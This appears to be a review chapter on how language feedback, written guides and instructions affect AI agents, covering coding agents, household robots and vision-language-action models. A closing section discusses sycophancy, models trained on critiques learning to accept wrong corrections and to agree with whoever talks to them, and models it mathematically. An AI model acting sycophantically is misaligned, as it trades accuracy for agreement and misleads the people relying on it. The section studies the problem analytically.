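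The main disadvantage of storing lessons in the weights is that they are hard to change there. If the robot's owner replaces sliding cupboard doors with hinged ones, someone can delete "the cupboards slide open" from the robot's prompt in seconds, but the network contains no such sentence to delete. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a system converts text into weights, current, outdated and unaffected information can become entangled, with no explicit way to separate them. Retraining can be fairly quick. Cursor can turn user feedback into a new version of Composer in about five hours, including tests for unexpected damage. But it needs large batches of feedback to make progress, so retraining this way isn't suited to fixing one wrong lesson.

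Changing the weights can also harm other abilities. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that repeated updates can make a model forget earlier knowledge, or turn passing feedback and the model's own errors into lasting behaviour. The damage was small in Hübotter and colleagues' experiment, where the average score on four tests unrelated to the training fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with their method and to 41.8 with GRPO.

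Written notes can go wrong too. Tayal and colleagues point out that a stored mistake can spread to later tasks, that old notes mislead an agent when its environment changes, and that a growing collection becomes harder to search. Still, a person can read the notes and find any bad ones.

*Position* (2026) argues for using both in sequence. New experience would go into the prompt first, then into a long-term store where the agent can refine it, and only gradually into the weights. The household robot would keep the location of today's bowls only in the prompt, while a way of searching that has worked in many kitchens would eventually become part of its policy.

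## What a teacher should say, and how often

A teacher watching the household robot could comment on its last move, tell it the next one, or explain how the cupboards open, and could speak at every step or only once. The best choice depends largely on how long the teacher will stay and what the robot could easily find out on its own.

### Feedback built from an expert's actions

Xi and colleagues compared hindsight and foresight feedback in four simulated environments.

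| Environment | Example task | Hindsight | Foresight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HomeGrid | Open the recycling bin | "You have gone to the wrong direction" | "Turn back" |
| ALFWorld, a household game played in text | Clean an object and put it away | The last action was a mistake | Take this action next |
| Messenger | Deliver the message | You are too close to the enemy | Go this way to dodge the enemy |
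| MetaWorld, a simulated robot arm | Put a wrench on a peg | "It's excellent to raise the gripper" | "It's time to grasp the wrench now" |

The agents used *offline* reinforcement learning, meaning they trained on recorded attempts and did not act until the test. To make the recordings, Xi and colleagues ran an expert program with 10 to 20% random noise, so it made mistakes and recovered from them. A script added feedback at each step, and GPT-4 rephrased each of the script's templates in 70 to 200 ways.

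The agent was a Decision Transformer, an existing type of network. It was trained to predict the next recorded action from the last few observations, actions and remarks, along with the reward still to be earned. At test, the experimenters set that reward high, and the agent produced the kind of action that preceded high rewards in the recordings. A pretrained model turned each sentence into a vector, so the agent didn't have to learn from scratch which sentences have similar meanings.

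During testing, GPT-4 served as the teacher. It received the script's remarks and the simulator's true state, and at each step chose whether to speak, what to mention and how to phrase it.

The average score across the four environments rose from 37.95% without language to 47.81% with both kinds of feedback in fixed wording, and to 57.95% with varied wording. Varying the wording therefore helped about as much as adding the feedback.

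Some agents were at a disadvantage in these averages because all of them received messages from GPT-4, including the one that had trained without feedback. In HomeGrid, Xi and colleagues also tested each agent with the kind of language it had trained on, so the no-language agent received none.

| Feedback in training | Reward, familiar language at test | Reward, GPT-4 as teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
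| None | 0.235 | 0.212 |
| Hindsight, fixed wording | 0.260 | 0.246 |
| Foresight, fixed wording | 0.305 | 0.262 |
| Both, fixed wording | 0.325 | 0.285 |
| Both, varied wording | 0.472 | 0.442 |

The disadvantage is small. With familiar language, foresight added almost three times as much as hindsight, and together they added nearly the sum of their separate gains. Varied wording added more than both.

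Xi and colleagues say varied wording helped because it gave agents a more flexible understanding of language. That can't be the whole explanation in HomeGrid, where the fixed-wording agent did much worse even when it heard only sentences it knew. The HomeGrid agents trained on just 100 recordings, and varied sentences may have made those recordings harder to memorise. Training another agent with equally varied but irrelevant remarks would have tested this.

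In Messenger, the no-language agent surprisingly beat the agents trained on only hindsight or only foresight in fixed wording, which did poorly with GPT-4's phrasing. Versions of those agents trained on varied wording beat the no-language agent. Like every Messenger agent, the no-language agent received the game's manual.

### New tasks, frequency and difficulty

Xi and colleagues also held back one task in each environment, such as heating food in ALFWorld, and later fine-tuned the agents on 5, 10 or 20 recordings of it. Agents trained with both kinds of feedback did about as well with 5 or 10 recordings as the others did with 20. In Messenger, where the new task reversed the order of the two goals, agents trained with both kinds scored 0.608 after 20 recordings, compared with 0.270 for the no-language agent.

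This comparison puts the no-language agent at a disadvantage, because it had to learn both the task and the meaning of the feedback from the same 20 recordings. It scored 0.323 when it adapted and took the test without feedback, but the other agent still received feedback. Neither version shows how much the earlier feedback had improved the other agent's understanding of the game itself.

Xi and colleagues varied the share of steps with feedback to find out how often a teacher should speak. Scores rose steadily with frequency in all four environments. The test did not account for the teacher's time or effort, and every remark was true and relevant, so the result doesn't show when a busy person could stop.

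Feedback helped most on tasks of middling difficulty. Xi and colleagues measured efficiency with a reward that shrinks when the agent takes a detour,

$$r_p = r \times \frac{L^*}{\max(L, L^*)},$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $L$ is the length of the agent's path and $L^*$ is the length of the expert's. They ranked tasks by how often agents without feedback succeeded, and plotted the gain from feedback against this ranking. The fitted curve rises and then falls as tasks get harder.

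The gains on easy tasks are small partly because an agent that already succeeds has little room to improve. The small gains on hard tasks are more informative, because there the agent had plenty of room to improve. An agent that followed a complete set of correct commands would have succeeded on those tasks too, so either the feedback left out a lot or the agent couldn't follow it well enough.

### Learning or obeying

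The main objection to these results is that foresight feedback names the expert's next action. The recordings mostly follow the expert, so a sentence naming the expert's action usually also names the action the network has to predict. The easiest thing for the network to learn is to follow the instruction. An agent that did this would improve when the teacher spoke more often, and it would adapt quickly to new tasks, because "go left" means the same thing in all of them.

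Xi and colleagues' best answer is a test in which the teacher gave no feedback. Agents trained with varied feedback did about as well as the no-language agent, and better in some environments. They take this as evidence that the agents trained with varied feedback have a "robust intrinsic understanding of the task".

The test does show that the agents hadn't become helpless without advice. But where their scores fell to the level of the no-language agent once the teacher went silent, they lost the entire gain. One would expect this from an obedient agent, but also from an agent that understood the feedback perfectly and then stopped receiving it, so the test can't distinguish between them. Only the environments where the agents stayed ahead without the teacher provide evidence that they internalised the feedback.

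The test with false feedback is better evidence that the agents don't blindly obey. Agents that received disturbed sentences at every step did about as well as the no-language agent, while an agent that followed constant wrong commands should have done much worse. However, only some of the disturbed sentences were misleading, so the test was milder than constant wrong commands would have been.

Hindsight feedback is another check because it doesn't name the next action. Xi and colleagues forced HomeGrid agents to make a mistake and then compared the agents' next action with the expert's.

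| Forced mistake | Correct next action, no language | Correct next action, hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving the wrong way | 37.6% | 46.2% |
| Picking up or dropping wrongly | 37.4% | 41.8% |
| Using the wrong action on a bin | 23.5% | 24.8% |

Hindsight feedback helped when knowing that an action was wrong was nearly enough to identify the right one. An agent that has gone the wrong way should turn back, and one that has wrongly picked something up should drop it. At the bin, ruling out the wrong action still left two possibilities. An agent reasoning by elimination would have been right at least half the time, but the gain was within the margin of error.

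Most of the gain therefore probably comes from following commands, or remarks that amount to commands. Following commands is still useful for a robot with a knowledgeable person beside it. To show that the agents understood more than commands, Xi and colleagues would have needed to test them with facts that name no action, such as which room the bottle is in.

### What to do and what is true

An agent that simply follows commands does well if its teacher speaks at every step, but badly if the teacher will soon leave. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out mathematically when a teacher should give "instructions", which are commands to take one particular action, and when to give "descriptions", which state how much some feature is worth. Instructions in this sense are more like foresight feedback than like the task instructions in HomeGrid.

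Their example is a guide advising a tourist who picks mushrooms. There are nine kinds, each combining one of three colours with one of three textures, and every patch contains three different kinds. The reward for picking mushroom $a$ is

$$R(a, w) = w^\top \phi(a),$$

where $\phi(a)$ marks which features the mushroom has and $w$ lists their values. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. A spotted green mushroom is thus worth 3.

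The guide knows these values, sees the first patch and can make one remark. The tourist then visits $H$ patches, including the first, and picks one mushroom from each. A tourist who has received a command takes the named mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A tourist who has received a description uses it to compare mushrooms, and has no opinion about the other features. The average value of a remark $u$ per patch is

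$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}(u),$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the expected reward in the first patch and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average over all 84 possible patches. Sumers and colleagues call $H$ the *horizon*. It measures how long the listener will have to manage on this one remark.

Suppose the first patch contains a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3). The table gives the total expected reward for a tourist who always acts on what the guide said.

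| Remark | First patch | Each later patch | 2 patches in all | 4 patches | 10 patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 2.93 | 6.79 |
| "Blue is −2" | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.96 | 3.89 | 9.68 |
| "Green is +2" | −1.33 | 1.29 | −0.05 | 2.52 | 10.24 |

The command quickly loses its value because only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom. The remark about blue works in the first patch and in most later ones. "Green is +2" doesn't help in the first patch, which has nothing green, but it becomes the best remark if the tourist will visit nine or more patches.

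For a single patch, three of the remarks tie in this simplified table. In Sumers and colleagues' model, a tourist who has heard a description sometimes still picks the wrong mushroom, which gives the command a slight advantage. The advantage grows with the number of mushrooms in the patch, because a command can always identify the best one, while a remark about one feature often can't.

People seem to follow this logic without being taught it. When Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants advise 28 tourists each, the participants mostly gave commands to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting two or four. Unlike the model, they nearly always told the truth, even though an exaggeration such as "spotted is +2" would sometimes have earned the tourist more.

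A listener can also learn more from a command by inferring why the teacher gave it. Sumers and colleagues built a *pragmatic* listener that infers which feature values and horizon would have made the remark a sensible choice. With the participants' actual remarks, it earned an average of 0.94 per future patch, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took them literally. The whole improvement came from commands, for which the average rose by 0.42, while for descriptions it fell by 0.07. It may have fallen partly because the pragmatic listener allowed for exaggeration, which was rare among the participants.

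The remarks also sped up trial and error. Over 25 picks, an agent that learned by itself missed out on 12.14 points of reward, while one that started with the pragmatic listener's conclusions missed out on 9.55. A single remark reduced that loss by about a fifth, though the agent still had much to explore.

Like Xu and colleagues' proofs, the model assumes that the listener already understands the words and that each decision is independent of the others. Its descriptions are also about what is valuable, while most HomeGrid hints are about where things are or how they work. The argument about the horizon should still apply, because "the cupboards slide open" is useful for as long as the cupboards stay the same, whereas "slide the left-hand door now" is useful once.

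What a teacher should say depends on how often the teacher speaks. If the teacher comments at every step, each remark only has to cover one step, so commands are enough. If Xi and colleagues' teacher speaks at only 20% of steps, each remark has to last for about five steps on average, and facts about the house should become more valuable relative to commands like "turn back". Xi and colleagues varied how often the teacher spoke but not the balance between commands and facts, so their results don't test this.

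### Demonstrations and rewards

A teacher could also show the agent what to do, or just reward it. We can use the mushroom example to roughly compare how much information each method conveys. If each of the six features could be worth −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible sets of values.

| What the learner gets | Sets of values still possible | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
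| The teacher picks the spotted red mushroom over the two blue ones | 7,105 | Which feature the teacher liked |
| A reward of exactly +1 for picking the spotted red mushroom | 2,500 | How to divide the point between red and spotted |
| "Blue is −2" | 3,125 | The value of every other feature |

By this count, the exact reward conveys slightly more than the sentence. But the learner has to pick the mushroom to get the reward, which is dangerous if the mushroom is poisonous. People also rarely give exact numbers. Sumers and colleagues cite research showing that people use rewards and punishments to communicate, rather than as the kind of signal that reinforcement learning is designed for.

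Sparse rewards convey much less information than a hint in language. A household robot needs about 3.6 bits to identify the right one of twelve combinations of cupboard and motion. Trying one combination and learning only whether it worked provides 0.4 bits on average, while "the bowls are in the left-hand cupboard" provides 2 bits.

A demonstration can convey the whole answer for one attempt, but it usually fits several explanations. A robot that watches someone slide open the left-hand cupboard can't tell whether the bowls are always there. It can infer more if it knows that the person is teaching and chose the example for a reason. Unlike a demonstration, language can also refer to things that aren't present, as when the guide mentions green in a patch with nothing green in it.

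The teacher's effort is harder to compare, and Sumers and colleagues didn't measure it for demonstrations or rewards. Their participants took an average of 18.5 minutes to read the rules and choose 36 remarks from menus, or at most about half a minute per remark. A person rewarding a robot only has to recognise success, but may have to do so thousands of times. Someone demonstrating a task has to be able to perform it, often by steering the robot. Speaking is easier if the robot has already learned the language.

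This advantage disappears if the teacher is a program that knows the right action at every step, as in Xi and colleagues' experiments. Such a program can demonstrate the action directly, without giving the agent a sentence to interpret. Language is still useful if it prepares the agent for people who will talk to it later, which is presumably why Xi and colleagues used GPT-4 to imitate such people.

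### Written guidance for coding agents

A teacher who only writes a guide is an extreme case of a teacher who leaves. Software developers now write many such guides for coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code. A *context file*, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, describes one project, and the agent typically receives it at the start of every session. A *skill* is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, which the agent can load when it needs them.

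Several groups have tested such guides by giving agents the same tasks with and without them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 87 tasks from eight fields, each paired with skills that experts had selected. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering, and *Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) tested 31 for web development. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studied context files.

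| Test | Guidance | Change in success, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Skills selected by experts | +16.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Skills the agent wrote itself | −8.1 to −11.5 |
| Han and colleagues | Public skills | +0.3 |
| Yang and Fan | Public skills | −1.3 to −4.2 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Context files written by developers | +2.4 (not significant) |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Context files written by a model | −0.5 and −2.0 (not significant) |

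The large gain in SkillsBench, from 33.9% to 50.5%, comes partly from how Li and colleagues chose their tasks. They rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and each remaining task came with skills that suited it. As *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out, an agent in normal use has to choose from whatever skills are installed.

The gain was also larger in natural science (28.8 points) than in software engineering (11.6) or mathematics (9.7), where models already know most of the usual procedures. That helps explain why Han and colleagues found so little benefit. Of their 98 skills, four helped significantly and two did significant harm. About five of 98 tests would appear significant at the usual 5% threshold even if no skill had any effect.

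Han and colleagues' best result is still believable because they could see what caused it. A skill for a configuration library called Viper raised the share of checks passed by 17.7 points, with gains under all four combinations of model and software. Without the skill, the agent wrote its own code in half of the runs instead of using the library that the task expected. The worst skill lowered the share by 17.0 points. In harmful cases like this, the agent copied the skill's templates even where they contradicted the task, for example by putting required files in the wrong place.

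Sometimes the length of a guide does more harm than its content. Yang and Fan also gave the agents an irrelevant skill of the same length, a control that a fair test of language needs. For Claude Sonnet 4, the irrelevant skill alone accounted for 3.3 of the 4.2 points lost. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, extra length was nearly harmless, and most of the loss came from the content of the relevant skills. All four models' scores fell most consistently on easy tasks, which they could mostly do without help.

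Shorter guides did better in SkillsBench too. Compact guides raised success by 19.0 points and standard-length ones by 21.5, while comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7. The figures for each length come from different tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

Agents follow written commands. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. The files also led agents to run more tests and read more code, which raised costs by about a fifth but didn't significantly raise success. These agents meet the first part of the definition of using a hint, because the words change what they do, but not the second, because the change doesn't help them.

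Project overviews were the least useful content. Agents with an overview took as long as agents without one to reach the files they had to change, presumably because they could find the files by searching. Overviews and similar background are still common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found project knowledge in 86.2% of the sets of instructions it examined.

This seems to contradict Sumers and colleagues' advice to describe things to a listener who will be left alone. But their tourist starts out knowing nothing about mushrooms and can't look anything up, whereas a coding agent knows the common tools and can read the whole project in seconds. A true description does little to help an agent that would have quickly found out the same thing itself.

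In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence for this explanation. They compared old and new versions of real skills on requests designed so that a newly added rule would apply. Across 16 models, the new rule raised the share of answers that followed it by 41 points on average. The gain came mainly from rules that named a command or file path missing from the old version. Final results improved by only about 10 points in the three agents that human judges assessed. When agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill, about half of the improvement in their actions remained.

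Warnings about what not to do may be especially valuable. Yang and Fan removed parts of five skill-and-project pairings that had helped, and found that lists of mistakes to avoid helped most reliably, though the estimate is imprecise. *Cortex* (2026) reports that randomly chosen rule files helped Claude Code as much as carefully selected ones. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), apparently describing the same experiment, adds that the only individual rules that helped were prohibitions. A prohibition rules out one bad option and leaves the rest open, so it is less likely than a template to override the task.

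A guide can also be worthwhile if it only saves time, but studies disagree on whether it does. Gloaguen and colleagues measured higher costs, while *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that context files cut both average running time and output by about 20%. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no clear effect on success in 17 tasks. The near-misses he examined came from faulty design or coding, which facts about the project would not have fixed.

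One file in Khatri's study, which included a warning that the project's full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes to run, did seem to save time. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 10 minutes sooner. The difference could be due to chance, since the comparison covers only five tasks. But the warning gave the agent the kind of fact it can't get from a quick look at the code and would otherwise learn only by waiting for the tests to finish.

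## When agents ignore, misread or wrongly trust what they are told

A coding agent can follow its context file and still do no better. Other agents ignore what they are told, misread it, or follow false advice. Any of these three failures can produce a low score, so an engineer can't tell from the score what to fix. Some remedies for ignored language make misreading worse, so a wrong guess about the cause can do harm.

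### When the scene gives the instruction away

The measure of influence $I(A; L \mid O)$, the amount by which the words settle the action given what the agent has observed, has a ceiling. Mutual information is symmetric, so the words tell us as much about the action as the action tells us about the words. We can therefore also write it as

$$I(A; L \mid O) = H(L \mid O) - H(L \mid A, O) \le H(L \mid O).$$

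The inequality holds because the entropy being subtracted can't be negative. $H(L \mid O)$ is how uncertain an onlooker is about the instruction after seeing the scene but before hearing the instruction. If the onlooker can guess the instruction from the scene, hearing it adds almost no information.

Most current robot policies learn by imitating recordings, and the ceiling $H(L \mid O)$ also limits what their training can gain from language. Training lowers the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid o, l)$, which can fall no lower than $H(A \mid O, L)$ if the policy uses the words and $H(A \mid O)$ if it doesn't. The difference is $I(A; L \mid O)$, which is at most $H(L \mid O)$, so using the words can never reduce the loss by more than that. If 95% of the recordings with a cupboard in view come with "open the cupboard" and 5% with "wipe the cupboard", $H(L \mid O)$ is 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit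 for an even split, and a policy that opens every cupboard it sees is right 95% of the time.

Lian and colleagues derived this bound in January 2026 to explain why their robot model did almost as well when they trained it without instructions. They then repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of tasks.

| LIBERO task set | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
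| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three sets, each scene belongs to one task. In Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear in ten different tasks, and the model without instructions succeeded about one time in ten, the rate expected from picking a task at random. The normal model succeeded 97.4% of the time, so the network can learn to use instructions when the recordings make it necessary.

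These comparisons involve two separately trained models, so they show that a model can do without the words, but not that the normal model ignores them. Another result from Lian and colleagues suggests that the normal model uses its instructions to some extent. When they trained both models on recordings of real robots and tested them in a simulator that looked different, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the normal one succeeded 55.2% of the time.

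*APT* and *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* add a second reason why policies tend to rely more on images than on instructions. A recording contains hundreds of images and movements but only one sentence, so the network trains on far more varied images than language. The images also reveal the task as the recording goes on. Once the arm is halfway to the drawer with a bowl in its gripper, the task is clear even if the starting scene was ambiguous, so a policy benefits from reading the instruction only in the first few moments.

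HomeGrid blocks this shortcut by generating a new world in every episode. A closed bin looks the same whether it needs a pedal, a grasp or a lift, so $H(L \mid O)$ for a dynamics hint is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits however well the agent knows the house. The task is similarly hard to guess from nine cells of floor and furniture.

Even when the ceiling $H(L \mid O)$ is high, an agent may not use the words. R2D2 trained under the same randomisation as Dynalang and still did worse with most hints. $H(L \mid O)$ also includes uncertainty about words that are irrelevant to the task. Random remarks about the weather would have a high $H(L \mid O)$, and the best policy would ignore them.

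### Giving one scene several instructions

The most direct remedy is to collect recordings that pair the same scene with different instructions. Lian and colleagues call this the fundamental solution, but recording robots is expensive. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds the missing instructions to existing recordings.

Their method looks for points where the robot could have done something else. If a recording shows the robot turning right towards a hallway, a vision-language model might propose the instruction "go to the door on the left" and the simple command "turn left". A second policy, trained only on such simple commands, then generates the movement for that command. The original image then appears with two instructions and two different movements, so a policy can't fit both without reading the instruction.

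Glossop and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on the same quantity. If $C$ is the simple command that a movement carries out, then

$$I(A; L \mid O) \ge H(C \mid O) - H(C \mid L, O).$$

The first term is large when each image allows several commands, and the second is small when each instruction implies only one command. If three commands are equally likely and the instruction fully specifies which one applies, the words must determine at least 1.6 bits of the action.

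They tested the resulting policy on a real robot with 27 instructions in office hallways, a kitchen and a park. They report that success improved by "27%" over an otherwise identical policy trained without the counterfactual labels, and also that it roughly doubled. Both can be true if they mean 27 percentage points, from about 27% to about 54%. A robot arm trained the same way also had twice the success rate of its baseline when there were other objects on the table, but the two arms did about equally well when only the target object was present. The bound predicts this, because an instruction adds little information when only one object is in view.

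Human judges rated about 70% of the counterfactual labels as correct, and about 60% of those written for what the robot had actually done. Most errors were about how the movement related to the surroundings. The label "turn left towards the door", given to a left turn that leads to a wall, still teaches the policy that "left" and "right" call for different movements. This may be why so many wrong labels did so little harm.

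Lian and colleagues' own remedy needs no new labels. During training, their network predicts the action once from the image alone and once from the image and the instruction. An extra training term aims to increase

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid o, l)}{p(a \mid o)},$$

whose average over the data is $I(A; L \mid O)$. In practice, they approximate it by how much the network's internal plan for an action helps to reconstruct the instruction. Success in the unfamiliar simulator rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. A change to the network that they made at the same time accounts for 2.3 of those 11.3 points. On a physical arm that had to pick out one of four vegetables, success rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 attempts. But no training objective can get around the ceiling. If every picture of a cupboard comes with "open the cupboard", the recordings contain nothing from which to learn what "wipe" means.

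Varied wording doesn't help with this failure, although it raised the scores of Xi and colleagues' agents. Ten equally common phrasings of one request add $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits to $H(L \mid O)$, but the right action is the same for all ten, so $I(A; L \mid O)$ doesn't change. Rephrasing helps an agent recognise a request in new words, but it doesn't give an agent that can guess the request from the scene any more reason to read it.

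### When a word becomes a movement

An agent can depend heavily on its instructions and still misunderstand them. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (April 2026) tested this with a simulated coffee-making task. The robot had to grasp one of two objects, which the instruction identified either by position ("top", "bottom") or by colour ("red", "blue"). When a training instruction named a colour, the red object was at the bottom, but in the test it was at the top. The robot had seen every object and practised every movement, so unfamiliar motions couldn't explain a failure.

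| Correct object grasped | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T-N1.6's row shows that its choice of object changed with the colour word. It got each colour wrong 95% of the time, whereas a model that always grasped the top object would have got every "red" right and every "blue" wrong. If every miss was a grasp of the other object, the colour word carried about 0.7 bits of information about its choice, out of a possible 1. Like the imaginary robot that always goes one cupboard too far, it responded consistently to instructions but misread them. It had learned "red" as an order to move down, and apparently "blue" as an order to move up.

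GR00T-N1.6 could have earned its perfect scores for "top" and "bottom" just by turning each word into a fixed movement. Moving up for "top" is right in every layout, so a model that used the same kind of rule for all four words would still get these two right.

The other two models failed differently. Being-H0.5 tended to go for the upper object whatever the instruction said, which is closer to ignoring the words. π0.5 often stopped moving. The researchers suspect that the learned meaning of "red" pulled it down while the image pulled it up, and the two cancelled out. All the scores are multiples of five, so each probably comes from only about 20 attempts.

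*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes such failures partly to the compromises that let a robot react quickly. When the researchers shrank a vision-language model from 8 billion to 2 billion parameters, its score on a test of locating things in images fell from 27.5 to 6.0. Extra training raised the score to 29.5, but reducing the input to a single small image then lowered it to 7.5. Poor visual perception may explain why robots confuse similar objects in clutter, but it doesn't explain GR00T-N1.6's colour scores, because a model that couldn't see which object was red would have been right about half the time.

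### Two shortcuts from the same training

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found two seemingly opposite failures among six robot models that had all learned the same LIBERO tasks: ignoring the instruction and following it too literally. They either swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction, or kept the scene and requested a different object in it. They then recorded where the gripper first closed.

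After the swap, five of the six models almost always went to the place where the object had been during training. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. The models could have been following either the scene or the instruction, because both would have led the arm to the old place. When given new requests, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went where the scene's original task would have sent them. π0 and π0-FAST, and usually π0.5, went to where the newly requested object had been in training, even though it was no longer there. Zhang and colleagues call the first behavior a *scene shortcut* and the second an *instruction shortcut*.

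The two shortcuts can come from the same recordings because each recorded scene had one instruction and one destination. If the scene $O$ is known, the instruction $L$ adds almost no information about the choice of destination $A$, and if the instruction is known, the scene adds almost none, so $I(A; L \mid O)$ and $I(A; O \mid L)$ are both close to zero. The recordings are therefore fitted equally well by a policy that recognises the scene, one that links the instruction to a fixed location, and one that looks for the object.

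The bound on $I(A; L \mid O)$ therefore explains why a policy can do well while ignoring language, but it doesn't predict that every policy will ignore it, so some other factor must also matter. The three π models share a pretrained vision-language model, which may be part of the reason, but Zhang and colleagues don't establish why the two groups differ.

To block both shortcuts, training has to vary the instruction within a scene and the object's location for a given instruction. HomeGrid does both. "Get the bottle" leads to the kitchen in one episode and the living room in the next, so the agent can't learn to match the phrase to a fixed location.

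Zhang and colleagues also looked inside π0.5 and found that it often knew where the object was. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of the model's attention to the word "bottle" that fell on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%, yet the arm still tended to go to the old one. The instruction can affect the arm by two routes in this network. It can first change how the network processes the image, which then guides the arm, or it can act on the arm's movements directly. Blocking each route in turn had opposite effects:

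| π0.5 | Reaches a moved object | Reaches an object in its usual place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 29 of 200 | Not reported for this comparison |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 of 200 | Not reported for this comparison |
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 | 199 of 200 |

(The 29 is lower than the earlier 42 because it excludes cases where the arm might have found the object by following a shortcut.) The route through the image guides the arm, but the direct route usually overrides it. In familiar scenes the robot barely needs the direct route, and nobody would notice the conflict, because both routes lead to the same place. By contrast, blocking either route didn't help π0 find moved objects, and its attention didn't follow them.

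### Remedies that pull against each other

Zhang and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a fix that needs no training. At each step, their method estimates how much each route contributes to the planned movement. It then adds five times the image route's contribution and subtracts the direct route's. On LIBERO's Object tasks with moved objects, π0.5 reached the right object 52.6% of the time with the method and 22.0% without it, and its success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the original tasks, its success rate fell from 96.7% to 95.2%.

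The method can only amplify what the model has already learned. It raised the number of reaches for moved milk from 0 to 46 out of 50, but it didn't help with barbecue sauce, because the model's attention barely favoured the sauce when the instruction named it. When objects had moved more than 30 centimetres, the arm reached half of them, but only 13% of the attempts succeeded. Zhang and colleagues chose the method's two settings using some of the starting positions they later tested on, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

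For comparison, they tried an existing method that strengthens the instruction as a whole. In π0.5, this also strengthened the shortcut. The arm reached a moved can of alphabet soup in 5 of 50 attempts, down from 21. It usually grasped the butter, which stood where the soup used to be. Success on the original tasks fell to 87.7%.

*APT* tests the remedy from Lian and colleagues with the same two changes, moved objects and new requests, and the results show a similar trade-off. The table averages the published success rates over the four LIBERO task sets.

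| Model | Moved objects | New requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| Lian and colleagues' model | 7% | 21% |
| *APT* | 27% | 28% |

Lian and colleagues' training made the robot much more responsive to new requests but worse at handling objects that had been moved. *APT* suggests that stressing the link between words and actions suppressed the visual cues the robot needed to adapt.

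*APT*'s own remedy separates vision from language in training. The part of the network that produces movements first trains on images and movements alone, to learn what the robot can do in a scene. It then receives instructions, which it uses to choose among those movements. The clearest evidence comes from a pick-and-place test, where adding the first stage raised the same network's success rate from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects, from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers, and from 34% to 58% when both the object and the surroundings were new.

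The LIBERO comparison is less secure, because Zhang and colleagues also tested APT and got different results. On three of the four task sets, they measured 30.9% for APT and 29.6% for π0.5 with new requests, so the large gap in the table almost disappeared. With moved objects, π0.5 did better, scoring 31.7% to APT's 18.8%. The two groups' set-ups must differ in some important way. Until somebody finds out how, the pick-and-place result is better evidence that the first stage helps.

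### Accepting a mistaken correction

An agent can also understand a sentence correctly but wrongly trust it. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, even when they are wrong. They also link incorrect feedback to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it.

The reason is easy to see in a simplified case. Suppose an agent's first answer is right with probability $q$. A critic objects to every wrong answer and also, by mistake, to a fraction $f$ of the right ones. If the agent accepts every objection, and accepting one always repairs a wrong answer and spoils a right one, its final accuracy is

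$$q(1-f) + (1-q) = 1 - qf.$$

An agent that ignored the critic would keep its original accuracy, $q$, so accepting everything the critic says is better only if $f < (1-q)/q$. The table shows the final accuracy of two agents that always accept what the critic says.

| Right answers that the critic objects to | Agent that starts at 80% | Agent that starts at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
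| 5% | 96% | 95% |
| 25% | 80% | 76% |
| 50% | 60% | 53% |

An agent should always defer to a perfect critic. The more accurate the agent, the fewer mistakes the critic can make before always deferring lowers the agent's accuracy. An agent whose first answers are right 95% of the time will lose accuracy if it always defers to a critic that objects to more than about one in twenty of its right answers.

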